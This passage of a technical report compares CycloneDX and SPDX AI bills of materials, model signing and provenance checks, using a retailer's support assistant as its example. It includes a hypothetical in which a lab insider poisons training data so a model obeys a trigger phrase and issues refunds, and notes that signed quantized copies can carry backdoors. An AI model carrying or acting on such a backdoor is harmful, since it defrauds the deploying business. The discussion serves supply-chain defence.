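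Version 3.1 of SPDX is also in development. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for testing on 26 January, warning that some features might change, and had not listed a final release in its news by August. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updated AI and Dataset profiles, new profiles for services and hardware, and an increase in relationship types from 59 to 76. The examples below use SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.7.

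### CycloneDX: lists of components

A CycloneDX file must identify its format as CycloneDX and give the format version. Everything else at the top level is optional, so a buyer who asks only for a valid CycloneDX file could receive one that lists nothing.

Most of the useful content in a CycloneDX file goes into a few lists. `components` holds software, hardware, models and data. `services` holds things the system calls but doesn't contain, such as a payment company's service. `dependencies` records which component needs which, and `vulnerabilities` records known flaws. `formulation` describes how someone made a component, including how they trained a model. Components can have external references, which are typed links to material outside the file, such as a model card or a security contact.

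In CycloneDX, a model has the component type `machine-learning-model`, and a dataset has the type `data`. A model's entry can contain a model card object, a structured version of the model cards that developers publish on model hubs. One part covers the model's parameters, including its task, architecture and datasets. Another covers benchmarks and other measurements, and a third covers intended users, technical limits, fairness and environmental impact.

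The entry below could describe the retailer's base model. All names, dates and hashes in these examples are invented. The examples omit the retailer's format conversion, which would add one more model to the chain.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "base-model",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Lab" },
  "supplier": { "name": "Hugging Face account examplelab" },
  "name": "examplelab/base-7b",
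  "version": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/examplelab/base-7b@0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
  "hashes": [
    {
      "alg": "SHA-256",
      "content": "a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4"
    }
  ],
  "externalReferences": [
    { "type": "model-card", "url": "docs/base-7b-model-card.md" }
  ]
}
```

The `type` line marks the component as a model. `bom-ref` is a label for referring to this entry elsewhere in the same file. `manufacturer` is the organisation that built the model, and `supplier` is where the retailer got it. Friedman and Leiserson found that the government lists lacked this distinction.

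The guide's example, for Alibaba's Qwen-7B, lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and "Hugging Face" as the supplier. A stranger's altered copy on Hugging Face would have the same supplier, so the field would not distinguish the two. The retailer's entry therefore names the Hugging Face account as the supplier.

`name` is the account and repository on the hub. Models often have no version numbers, so `version` contains the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. `purl` contains the package URL. `hashes` gives the hash algorithm and the weights file's hash, and the external reference points to the retailer's saved copy of the model card.

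A repository can contain several weights files. The guide's example is a repository that offers Qwen3-8B in several quantizations, which are versions that store the weights less precisely and need less memory. A package URL for the whole repository wouldn't show which file the retailer's server runs, so OWASP recommends describing each file as a separate component. The retailer would then put each file's hash in that file's entry.

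The entry for the support tickets is shorter:

```json
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "tickets-2026-08",
  "name": "support-tickets",
  "version": "2026-08-31",
  "data": [
    {
      "type": "dataset",
      "description": "Tickets by customers and staff, 2022-2026; names and near-identical complaints removed",
      "classification": "confidential",
      "sensitiveData": ["Complaints may contain home addresses"]
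    }
  ]
}
```

The outer `type` marks the component as data, and the inner `type` specifies a dataset rather than, for example, a configuration file. `bom-ref` and `name` work as they do for the model. `version` holds the training set's date, which the G7 list has no element for. The remaining lines describe in free text where the tickets came from, how confidential they are and what sensitive material they contain. The tickets and the adapter should each have a `hashes` entry in the same form as the base model's, but these are omitted here to save space.

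The adapter's entry connects the other two:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "support-adapter",
  "name": "support-adapter",
  "version": "3",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "examplelab/base-7b",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/examplelab/base-7b@0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567"
      }
    ]
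  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "customer support",
      "datasets": [
        { "ref": "tickets-2026-08" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `pedigree` field follows the usual type, label, name and version, and records a component's origins. Its `ancestors` list shows that the adapter derives from the base model. The ancestor is a small component description with a type, a name and a package URL. It can't reuse the label `base-model` because each `bom-ref` may occur only once in a file, so a program has to compare package URLs to match the ancestor to the base model. Inside the model card, `task` gives the adapter's purpose, and `datasets` refers to the tickets by their label.

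One more fragment, at the top level of the file, records that the adapter can't run without the base model:

```json
{
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "support-adapter", "dependsOn": ["base-model"] }
  ]
}
```

In a CycloneDX dependency entry, `ref` identifies the component that needs something and `dependsOn` lists what it needs. An adapter is derived from its base model and also depends on it. A converted copy of a model doesn't depend on the original, so only `pedigree` would record the link between them.

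### SPDX 3: elements and relationships

Everything an SPDX 3 file describes is an element with its own identifier. Relationships are elements too, and each one points from one element to one or more others. SPDX's *RelationshipType* advises choosing names that complete a sentence, so "adapter, trainedOn, tickets" reads as "the adapter has been trained on the tickets". Other types include `testedOn`, `dependsOn`, `descendantOf` and `hasVariant`.

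The SPDX relationship type `hasDataFile` connects a program to a file that stores data for it, and SPDX gives index files and AI model files as examples. The retailer could use this type to attach the document index, which fits awkwardly in the G7 list, to the assistant. The relationship doesn't imply a dependency, so a tool that follows only `dependsOn` would miss the index.

SPDX groups its fields into profiles, each of which covers one subject and has its own rules. The AI profile adds an element type called AIPackage, and the Dataset profile adds one called DatasetPackage. Both types inherit the ordinary software package's fields for a name, a version and a hash.

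*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of added fields as 36, but its breakdown of 20 AI fields and 18 dataset fields adds up to 38. The ISO draft defines 20 and 13, a total of 33. Part of the difference probably comes from fields that the Dataset profile requires but other profiles define, such as the download location. The AI fields cover matters such as training, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), test results, known limits, safety risk and energy use. The dataset fields cover how the data was collected and cleaned, how noisy or biased it is, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

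The base model looks like this in SPDX:

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:base-model",
  "creationInfo": "_:retailer-record",
  "name": "examplelab/base-7b",
  "originatedBy": ["urn:example:example-lab"],
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:hub-account-examplelab",
  "releaseTime": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z",
  "verifiedUsing": [
    {
      "type": "Hash",
      "algorithm": "sha256",
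      "hashValue": "a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4"
    }
  ],
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_packageVersion": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
  "software_packageUrl": "pkg:huggingface/examplelab/base-7b@0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
  "software_downloadLocation": "hf://examplelab/base-7b"
}
```

The prefix in `ai_AIPackage` shows which profile defines the type, and the `software_` prefix does the same for the last four lines. `spdxId` is the element's identifier. `creationInfo` points to a short block, shown below, that records who wrote the description. `name` is the same as in CycloneDX. `originatedBy` and `suppliedBy` correspond to CycloneDX's manufacturer and supplier, but they point to separate elements for the organisations. `releaseTime` is when the model came out, and `verifiedUsing` holds the hash. The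 last four lines give the element's purpose, version, package URL and download location.

```json
{
  "type": "CreationInfo",
  "@id": "_:retailer-record",
  "specVersion": "3.0.1",
  "created": "2026-10-01T09:00:00Z",
  "createdBy": ["urn:example:retailer"]
}
```

This block contains its own type and local label, the SPDX version, the time of writing and the author. Each element refers to such a block, so the retailer could put the model maker's description beside its own and still show who wrote each. In CycloneDX 1.7, the `citations` list similarly records who supplied particular fields.

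The tickets become a dataset element:

```json
{
  "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:tickets-2026-08",
  "creationInfo": "_:retailer-record",
  "name": "support-tickets",
  "originatedBy": ["urn:example:retailer"],
  "builtTime": "2026-08-31T00:00:00Z",
  "releaseTime": "2026-08-31T00:00:00Z",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "data",
  "software_downloadLocation": "s3://retailer-training/tickets-2026-08",
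  "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
  "dataset_dataCollectionProcess": "Written by customers and staff, 2022-2026",
  "dataset_dataPreprocessing": ["Removed names and near-identical complaints"],
  "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "yes"
}
```

The first four lines follow the pattern of the base model. The next three give the organisation behind the dataset and the times when it assembled this version and released it for use. The lines after that give the dataset's purpose and storage location. The last four lines state that the data is text, describe how it originated and what the engineers did to it, and state that it contains sensitive personal information. The final field accepts only "yes", "no" or "no assertion", so a program can search it more reliably than CycloneDX's free-text description.

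The adapter needs its own element before anything can point to it:

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:support-adapter",
  "creationInfo": "_:retailer-record",
  "name": "support-adapter",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:retailer",
  "releaseTime": "2026-09-07T00:00:00Z",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_packageVersion": "3",
  "software_downloadLocation": "s3://retailer-models/support-adapter-3"
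}
```

Every line has the same meaning as in the base model's element, with the retailer as supplier. Nothing here mentions the base model or the tickets. Two relationships do that:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:adapter-from-base",
    "creationInfo": "_:retailer-record",
    "from": "urn:example:support-adapter",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:base-model"]
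  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:adapter-from-tickets",
    "creationInfo": "_:retailer-record",
    "from": "urn:example:support-adapter",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:tickets-2026-08"]
  }
]
```

Each relationship has a type, an identifier and an author like any other element. Its `from`, `relationshipType` and `to` fields specify what is related and how. One relationship records that the adapter is a descendant of the base model, and another records that the adapter was trained on the tickets. A third, of type `dependsOn`, would record that the adapter needs the base model to run.

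SPDX also has `ancestorOf`, which records the same relationship in the opposite direction. One supplier may list the adapter as a descendant of the base model, while another lists the base model as an ancestor of the adapter, so a search for every model affected by a backdoor has to check both relationships. Neither format's basic link shows whether the descendant was fine-tuned, converted or merged from several models, though an author can add a note. Rajbahadur and colleagues plan to improve how SPDX records fine-tuning in version 3.1.

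These fragments still lack the opening lines of an SPDX file, the elements for the organisations, and licences. SPDX's *Dataset* page requires each dataset to have exactly one relationship to a declared licence and one to a concluded licence, and SPDX's *AI* page sets a similar rule for models. The declared licence is the one found with the item, while the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. The three items would therefore need six more relationships to meet the rules of both profiles. Neither profile makes a hash compulsory, which suggests that concern about licensing shaped the minimum requirements more than concern about tampering did.

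Some of the maintainers' published examples contain errors, so it is worth running anything based on them through a validator. The minimal model on the SPDX AI Working Group's site omits the SPDX version, which the specification requires, from its creation block. OWASP's Qwen-7B example is missing a comma and gives the manufacturer as plain text where the schema requires an object. OWASP labels an earlier version of that example as pseudocode.

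### A yes-or-no field for autonomy

The AI profile's `autonomyType` field records whether a system can decide or act without human involvement, a property that the G7 agencies left out. Its values are again "yes", "no" and "no assertion". An AIPackage can describe a whole system as well as a model, so the retailer could create one for the assistant. It would enter "yes", because the assistant issues small refunds by itself.

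The field wouldn't distinguish a limit of £50 from no limit, but a buyer could use it to quickly pick out the suppliers whose systems act alone and then ask them what limits apply.

### Where the G7 elements fit

The table matches security-related G7 elements to fields in the two formats. "Free text" means a person can read the answer but a program can't rely on its wording. "Extension" means the author has to add a name and value that the format doesn't define.

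| G7 element | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | `purl` | `packageUrl` |
| Model producer | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` |
| Model hash value | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Dependency relationship, where one model derives from another | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | `descendantOf` or `ancestorOf` |
| Dataset dependency relationship | `datasets` in the model card | `trainedOn`, `testedOn` |
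| Dataset provenance | Mostly free text: `description` | `originatedBy`; otherwise free text: `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing` |
| Dataset sensitivity | Free text: `classification`, `sensitiveData` | `confidentialityLevel`, `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` |
| System data flow | `data` in a service's entry; otherwise free text | Free text: `comment` |
| Infrastructure software | `components`, `dependencies` | Software packages joined by `dependsOn` |
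| Security controls | `declarations`, for requirements of a defined standard; otherwise extension: `properties` | Free text: `comment`; or extension |
| Vulnerability referencing | `vulnerabilities` | Vulnerability elements and their relationships |

Both formats record identity, integrity and derivation well. They are weaker at recording what the running system does and what limits it, which is the information that matters most against prompt injection. The retailer can record in CycloneDX that refund instructions flow into the payment company's service, because a service's entry has fields for the direction and classification of data. The path from the public forum to the document index is harder to record, and the retailer would probably have to record the £50 approval limit as a property with a name it made up.

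A match in such a table can also be less exact than it appears. The outside developers' machine-readable edition of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list treats the model producer as a close match for a component's supplier. Both formats record the producer and the supplier separately, so a conversion program that relies on this match could name the hub account instead of the laboratory.

### What conversion loses

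If a partner wants SPDX and the retailer has only CycloneDX, names, versions, package URLs and hashes should convert easily. The adapter's ancestor becomes a `descendantOf` relationship, but the conversion program must identify the ancestor and the base model as the same item. Otherwise, the graph contains two base models, and a warning attached to one may never reach the adapter.

Training data is harder to convert. A CycloneDX model card lists training and test datasets together, and a bare reference, such as the one to the tickets, doesn't state which use applies. A program that converts every reference to `trainedOn` in SPDX will sometimes be wrong. Converting from SPDX to CycloneDX puts `trainedOn` and `testedOn` datasets in the same list, which loses the distinction between them. That distinction is useful to an investigator because a poisoned training set can put a backdoor into a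 model, while a poisoned test set can only hide one.

SPDX 3.0.1 also has no profile for services, so a converter would have to record the payment company as a general package with a comment and describe the direction of the data in prose. The service profile in the 3.1 candidate may solve this. In the other direction, most of SPDX's 59 relationship types have no exact counterpart in CycloneDX, and `autonomyType` has no field there, so a careful conversion would store them as properties.

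The SPDX maintainers have addressed one of these problems in the ISO draft, which includes an extension that keeps the name and value of each CycloneDX property. Converting the retailer's record to SPDX would therefore preserve its approval limit, although a program not written to handle the retailer's property name still couldn't interpret it.

Any signature on the original file also does not cover the converted copy, because the contents differ. The retailer should therefore keep the original and treat the copy as a convenience for the partner.

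### How the SPDX profiles came about

The working group behind the AI and Dataset profiles formed in 2021 and met online for an hour each week. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, though only 20 of them had attended more than six. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that the group considered 103 candidate fields, drawing on model cards and similar documents for datasets. To be included, a field had to be relevant, there had to be a way to represent it, and the group had to agree that it was necessary.

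The group made only five fields compulsory for models and six for datasets, because practitioners resisted early drafts meant to record everything. Most organisations don't keep information in that much detail. The group also created a single field for documented biases instead of listing every possible kind.

Outsiders also changed the design. A question at a 2023 conference about searching the energy and performance fields led the group to replace free text with structured values. The group accepted 16 of the 20 changes to the AI material proposed in the public consultation that began in May 2023.

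Rajbahadur and colleagues present this history as action research, in which researchers try to improve a practice while studying it, though they acknowledge that they applied the label afterwards. Several of them helped write the profiles, and Bennet co-chairs the group responsible for them. Their paper is therefore a good source on how the work went, but its favourable test results need closer scrutiny.

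### Four tests of the profiles

The paper reports four validations, summarised here with their main limits.

| Validation | Design | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and standards | Two authors mapped requirements to fields; two others reviewed the mapping | 13 of 14 items under two articles of the EU AI Act; all medical-device items; over 90% for the IEEE 7000 series | Free-text fields count as coverage |
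| Industry use cases | One author extracted 46 requirements from eight studies; another checked them | All 46 representable | The authors chose the studies and did the mapping |
| Interviews | Ten practitioners described their needs without seeing the fields | Everything mapped except configuration and deployment | Small sample, recruited partly through professional networks |
| Company trial | A team compared the fields with a software company's internal checklists | All developer checklist items covered; 60% of model card fields obtainable | One unnamed company |

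The legal comparison focused on the EU AI Act's registration requirement for high-risk systems and its provisions on testing them. Only a way to record which parties took part in testing was missing. The gaps for the IEEE 7000 series, a set of standards on ethical design, included rules on children's data. Rajbahadur and colleagues concede that the good result for medical devices came partly from fields for summaries and descriptions, which limit automation. A comment field can hold almost any required information, so a high percentage means that the information can be recorded, but not necessarily that two suppliers would record it in the same way.

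The use cases came from a CISA-convened group, which published six of them in June 2025. The authors merged these into three themes, found eight studies covering them and turned the studies into specific requirements. One of the studies was an earlier paper by Rajbahadur himself. The authors then showed the mapping to 12 participants in the CISA-convened group and four in the SPDX working group. Authors who belonged to the working group did not take part in this review. The reviewers were broadly positive but said that a line-by-line check would take more time. The perfect score is weak evidence that the profiles are complete, because the authors selected, extracted and matched the requirements themselves.

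The interviews are more convincing because the ten practitioners hadn't seen the proposed fields. Each spoke for 30 to 60 minutes about what they would need to trace an AI system. A chief operating officer in healthcare software called traceability "a general mystery across the industry". But the authors decided which answer matched which field, and the interviews took place between 2022 and mid-2023, while the group was still revising the fields. The answers could therefore have influenced the fields they were later used to validate.

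The two subjects that didn't fit matter to the retailer, because a refund limit is a configuration setting and the tools the assistant can reach depend on how the retailer deployed it. Rajbahadur and colleagues postponed both to a later version because the information is complex to capture. They also want SPDX 3.1 to cover agents' identities and capabilities, and to link datasets to prompts and retrieved text.

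In the company trial, a team of security architects, data scientists and developers worked from June to September 2024. The paper's acknowledgements name two people outside its author list for their part in this validation, which gives it some independence. The team found that the fields covered the developers' ethics checklist and that 40% of the fields for third-party models could be filled in automatically. The paper doesn't give the number of models or list the missing fields, so it is hard to know how far the results would apply elsewhere.

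None of the four tests measured whether an SPDX record helped anyone find a tampered model or respond to an incident faster, and none compared SPDX with CycloneDX. Someone without a stake in either format could map the same 46 requirements to both and count how many fit a structured field in each and how many fit only free text. That study would take fairly little work and would be more useful to a buyer than another coverage figure for one format.

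### The case for each format

OWASP presents CycloneDX as a general-purpose bill of materials for software, hardware, services and more, with priority given to features that help reduce risk. A model therefore sits in the same inventory as the ordinary software around it, and security teams can use the rest of CycloneDX, including its vulnerability records, without learning a second system. In its guide, OWASP argues that an ML-BOM can help a company spot malicious models and vulnerable dependencies before they reach a live application, and that it also helps with audits, tracing data and reproducing a model's results.

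The SPDX maintainers emphasise the connections between parts of the supply chain. Bennet describes SPDX 3.1 as supporting a knowledge graph of the full supply chain for products and systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Rajbahadur and colleagues argue that models and datasets should be treated as full parts of that chain, because separate model cards and dataset descriptions disconnect them from the software that uses them. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX 3.0 Revolutionizes Software Management in Systems* (2024) calls SPDX the world's most widely used format for communicating SBOMs. This is the maintainers' own description, and much of SPDX's use predates version 3.

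Rajbahadur and colleagues also criticise the CycloneDX ML-BOM for not capturing the full complexity of a model's life cycle. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the `formulation` list, which Ecma describes as covering model training, deployment and testing. They are more convincing when they call CycloneDX a credible alternative and say they do not intend to present SPDX as the definitive answer.

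For the retailer, with three models and one payment service, CycloneDX is probably the easier choice because it has a dedicated place for the service and needs fewer entries to describe the adapter. A bank with hundreds of models would gain more from SPDX, because a single search through a well-kept graph could find every model derived from one with a newly reported backdoor.

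## Whether the records can be filled in, checked and matched to known flaws

An engineer at the retailer could write the entries for three models by hand in an afternoon. The serving library's dependencies would take far longer, and every new version of the adapter needs a new record, so a program will have to fill in most of the entries. Someone must then be able to check the record against the files on the server, and other programs must be able to match its entries to flaws that researchers report. Programs fill in names and hashes well but can extract little information about training. Checking the record against the files works until somebody converts the model, and matching entries to known flaws works for ordinary software but hardly at all for weights.

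### What a program can read

Hugging Face supplies part of the record automatically. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a program can retrieve any model's identifier, author, task, supporting library, creation date and tags from the site.

AIROM, an open-source scanner, gets more information from the files themselves. It recognises weights files by their first bytes and reads the architecture, parameter count and precision from their headers. It never loads the model, so any malicious code in the file doesn't run. It also detects adapters and links them to their base models.

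Almost everything else depends on what the maker wrote in the model card or what the retailer's own staff know.

| Entry in the retailer's record | Can a program fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Name, commit hash, package URL | Yes, from the hub |
| File hashes, architecture, precision | Yes, from the files |
| The adapter's base model | Usually, from the adapter's configuration |
| Licence | It can copy the label, but a person has to judge whether the label is right |
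| The base model's training data | Only if the maker declared it |
| Who wrote the support tickets, and what engineers removed | No |
| The £50 approval limit | No, unless someone writes a program for that purpose |

### How much public models disclose

OWASP offers a free generator that takes the name of a Hugging Face model and produces a CycloneDX file with a completeness score. Its developers first presented it at the RSAC security conference in 2025, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

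| Field | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version, package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average score is less impressive than it sounds. The tool scores five categories by the share of fields present, multiplied by a weight. With the average share for each category, the sum is

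20 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.8175 + 30 × 0.1951 + 10 × 0.6802 ≈ 57.0,

and penalties for missing fields then remove about 5%. The first 20 points are for required fields such as the format version and the file's serial number, which the generator can supply itself. The category worth 30 points, where the average share was under 20%, covers the model card, and this is where a buyer would look for training data and known limits.

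Counting filled-in fields can also overstate how much information the records contain. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no stated intended use for any of the models, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that roughly 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. Makers evidently write about use, but the generator seems to miss it when it appears in ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Their figures are best read as a measure of what this generator could recover, which is less than what makers disclosed.

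The autonomy field was also empty in every record. That is less worrying, because a base model on a hub doesn't act on its own until somebody connects it to a tool. The retailer's engineers would have to fill in the field for the finished assistant.

Documentation rates across the whole hub are much lower. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of Hugging Face models had no model card and only 8% gave licence details. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% declare training data, compared with the 39% that had dataset information in Erfan and colleagues' sample. Much of the difference probably comes from the download threshold, since the hub holds many experiments that nobody else uses. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a retailer choosing a popular model.

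The link from a model to its parent is the most useful field for tracing a backdoor. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed these links for Hugging Face models with at least one "like", added the ancestors they found, and tried to trace all 152,246 models back to training data. They succeeded for 39,942, or about 26%. Nearly a fifth of the distinct dataset names that makers gave did not match any dataset the team could identify.

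Licence labels, by contrast, are often present but unsupported. Permissive licences such as MIT let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the licence text. A generator would copy "MIT" into the record and count the field as complete. SPDX's separate entry for a concluded licence helps here only if a person has looked at the repository before filling it in.

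*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a model card was and how well the model performed. It also found that the scores makers reported often differed from measured ones.

### Tests of the generators

In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tested another generator for Hugging Face on a sample of 312 models. It retrieved the essential fields but could do little more because the model cards were too incomplete and varied.

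A company's own models are easier to document in one respect, because the company can log its training runs. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that reads these logs from MLflow, a program for tracking machine learning experiments, and writes SPDX records. A language model drafts the prose fields from the code and documentation. The team graded 124 fields from eight open-source projects and rated 59% as perfect and 32% as good. The remaining fields, about 11, had substantial gaps or factual errors.

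These results are promising, but the test conditions favoured the tool. The team graded its own work, and it also added MLflow to the eight projects itself, so the logs were in good order. Fields copied from logs did best. The language model sometimes invented details, and a model's limitations often couldn't be worked out from the code. An invented limitation does more harm than a blank, because the reader can't tell it from a real one. The retailer could let such a tool fill in hyperparameters automatically but should have an engineer approve every sentence.

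SBOM generators for ordinary software are older, but they also make mistakes. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four generators with hand-built component lists for Python, Java and JavaScript projects. In one of these languages, Microsoft's tool found 80.3% of the components and reported the right version for 88.8% of those it found. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 71% of real components listed with the correct version.

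This undermines the main inference CISA wants recipients to draw, which is that a flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. If a tool misses a fifth of the components, this inference will sometimes be wrong, and the recipient won't know when. CISA suggests using binary analysis, which examines the finished program, to look for components the SBOM omits. The retailer could do this for its serving library, where an unlisted dependency is most likely.

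### Signing a model, step by step

Once the retailer has a record, it needs evidence that the files on its server are the ones described. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it treats a model as a collection of files and signs them together:

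1. The publisher's tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process.
2. It writes the hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model, so the model's own files don't change.
5. The recipient's tool hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and verifies the signature.

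Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't keep the genuine weights and quietly replace the tokenizer.

Publishers can sign with their own long-term keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't require them. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) points out that this approach greatly reduces the work of managing keys.

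The recipient still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives verification commands in which the recipient supplies the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. A stranger can upload an altered copy of a famous model and sign it with his own valid account. If the recipient copies the expected identity from the stranger's page, the check will succeed. The recipient should get the identity from somewhere else, such as the laboratory's own website.

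A signature also has to be checked to offer any protection. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that signature checks were still enforced manually when model servers downloaded models. An add-on from the Sigstore project can verify a model before its server starts, but only on servers that an administrator has labelled for it. The retailer should therefore make its loading script refuse any model that fails the check.

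*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a deployed system may combine models, adapters and prompt templates as it runs, with different parties responsible for each. The laboratory can sign the base model and the retailer can sign the adapter, but neither signature covers the combination, so the retailer would also need a signed record of which adapter belongs with which base model.

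### Claims about the process

A signature on a model does not show how the model was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording that information in a form others can verify. A SLSA attestation records who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the inputs. The attestation is most convincing when an automated service produces it and the developer cannot edit it.

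The same approach can work for training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research tool that issues a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and the computing environment. If the adapter's training job produced such a record, an investigator could confirm which set of tickets was used to train version 3 without relying on anyone's memory.

Neither SLSA nor a signature covers the route from the publisher to the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a file uploaded to two registries carries the same signature in both, so the signature doesn't show the recipient which one delivered it. This matters if the retailer permits downloads only from a registry that scans its contents.

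### A poisoned model with perfect papers

Four claims about a model are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unchanged | Hashes that match the manifest | The publisher hashed a bad model |
| A named party released them | A valid signature from the expected identity | That party is dishonest or careless, or has lost control of its account |
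| The maker trained the model as described | An attestation from a trustworthy training service | The description is accurate and includes poisoned data |
| The model behaves safely | Tests, and limits on what its output can do | No test contains the trigger |

Suppose a dishonest employee at the laboratory that makes the retailer's base model secretly adds training examples that teach the model to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase. The training service hashes the dataset, runs the documented script and issues an accurate attestation. The laboratory, unaware of the tampering, signs the finished model, and every check succeeds when the retailer downloads it.

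The first three claims are all true here: the files are the ones that were released, the laboratory did release them, and it trained the model on exactly the data it listed. The model still pays out a refund when a customer types the phrase, so the three claims don't establish the fourth. Better cryptography wouldn't change that, because nobody gave the signing tools false information. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly cautions against automatically treating signatures, attestations or bills of materials as proof that a system is safe.

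Once someone discovers the poisoning, the laboratory can use the dataset's hash in the attestation to find every other model it trained on the same data. The signature identifies the organisation responsible for the release. If the attacker had instead tampered with the model after signing, the signature check would have detected the change. Signing protects the retailer against attackers outside the organisation whose signature it trusts.

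### The copy that people actually run

Many users run a smaller, quantized copy of a model, often made by someone else, instead of the files the laboratory signed. The copy's hash differs from the original's, so the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. If the converter signs the copy, the signature shows who converted it but not that the result is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy.

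A stronger check would be to repeat the conversion and compare the results byte for byte. Software projects already check programs this way. More than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, are identical when an independent machine rebuilds them.

Liu and Tsai checked how many models could be tested the same way. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and excluded two that had no weights file. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, and 19 model cards named the release of the conversion software. No repository recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the conversion program, and GGUF has no field for it.

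The zero reflects only what was disclosed, and a checker who supplies the missing details can sometimes reproduce the files. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the information on the cards. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, a list of which parts to store at which precision, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

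The retailer can fix this problem because it converts its own base model and can choose the compiler setting. One setting produced identical files on every platform Liu and Tsai tested, and it worsened a standard measure of the model's predictions by only 0.06%. If the retailer uses that setting, records the software release and keeps the calibration data with its hash, an auditor could later repeat the conversion and confirm that nobody had altered the copy.

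Even an exact match only links the copy to the original. If the original was malicious, a conversion done honestly still produces a malicious model, and Liu and Tsai state that repeating the conversion does not help the verifier in that case.

### From a package URL to an advisory

The retailer's record is now filled in and checked. Its main use will come when somebody reports a flaw in one of the parts.

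For ordinary software, matching a record to known flaws is fairly mechanical. Suppose the record lists the serving library as `pkg:pypi/example-serve@0.9.1`, an invented package. A scanner splits this package URL into the registry, the name and the version. It searches a database of security advisories for that name in that registry and finds one that lists a CVE affecting every version before 0.9.3. Since 0.9.1 is earlier, the scanner raises an alert, without anyone at the retailer having to read the advisory or remember that the library was there.

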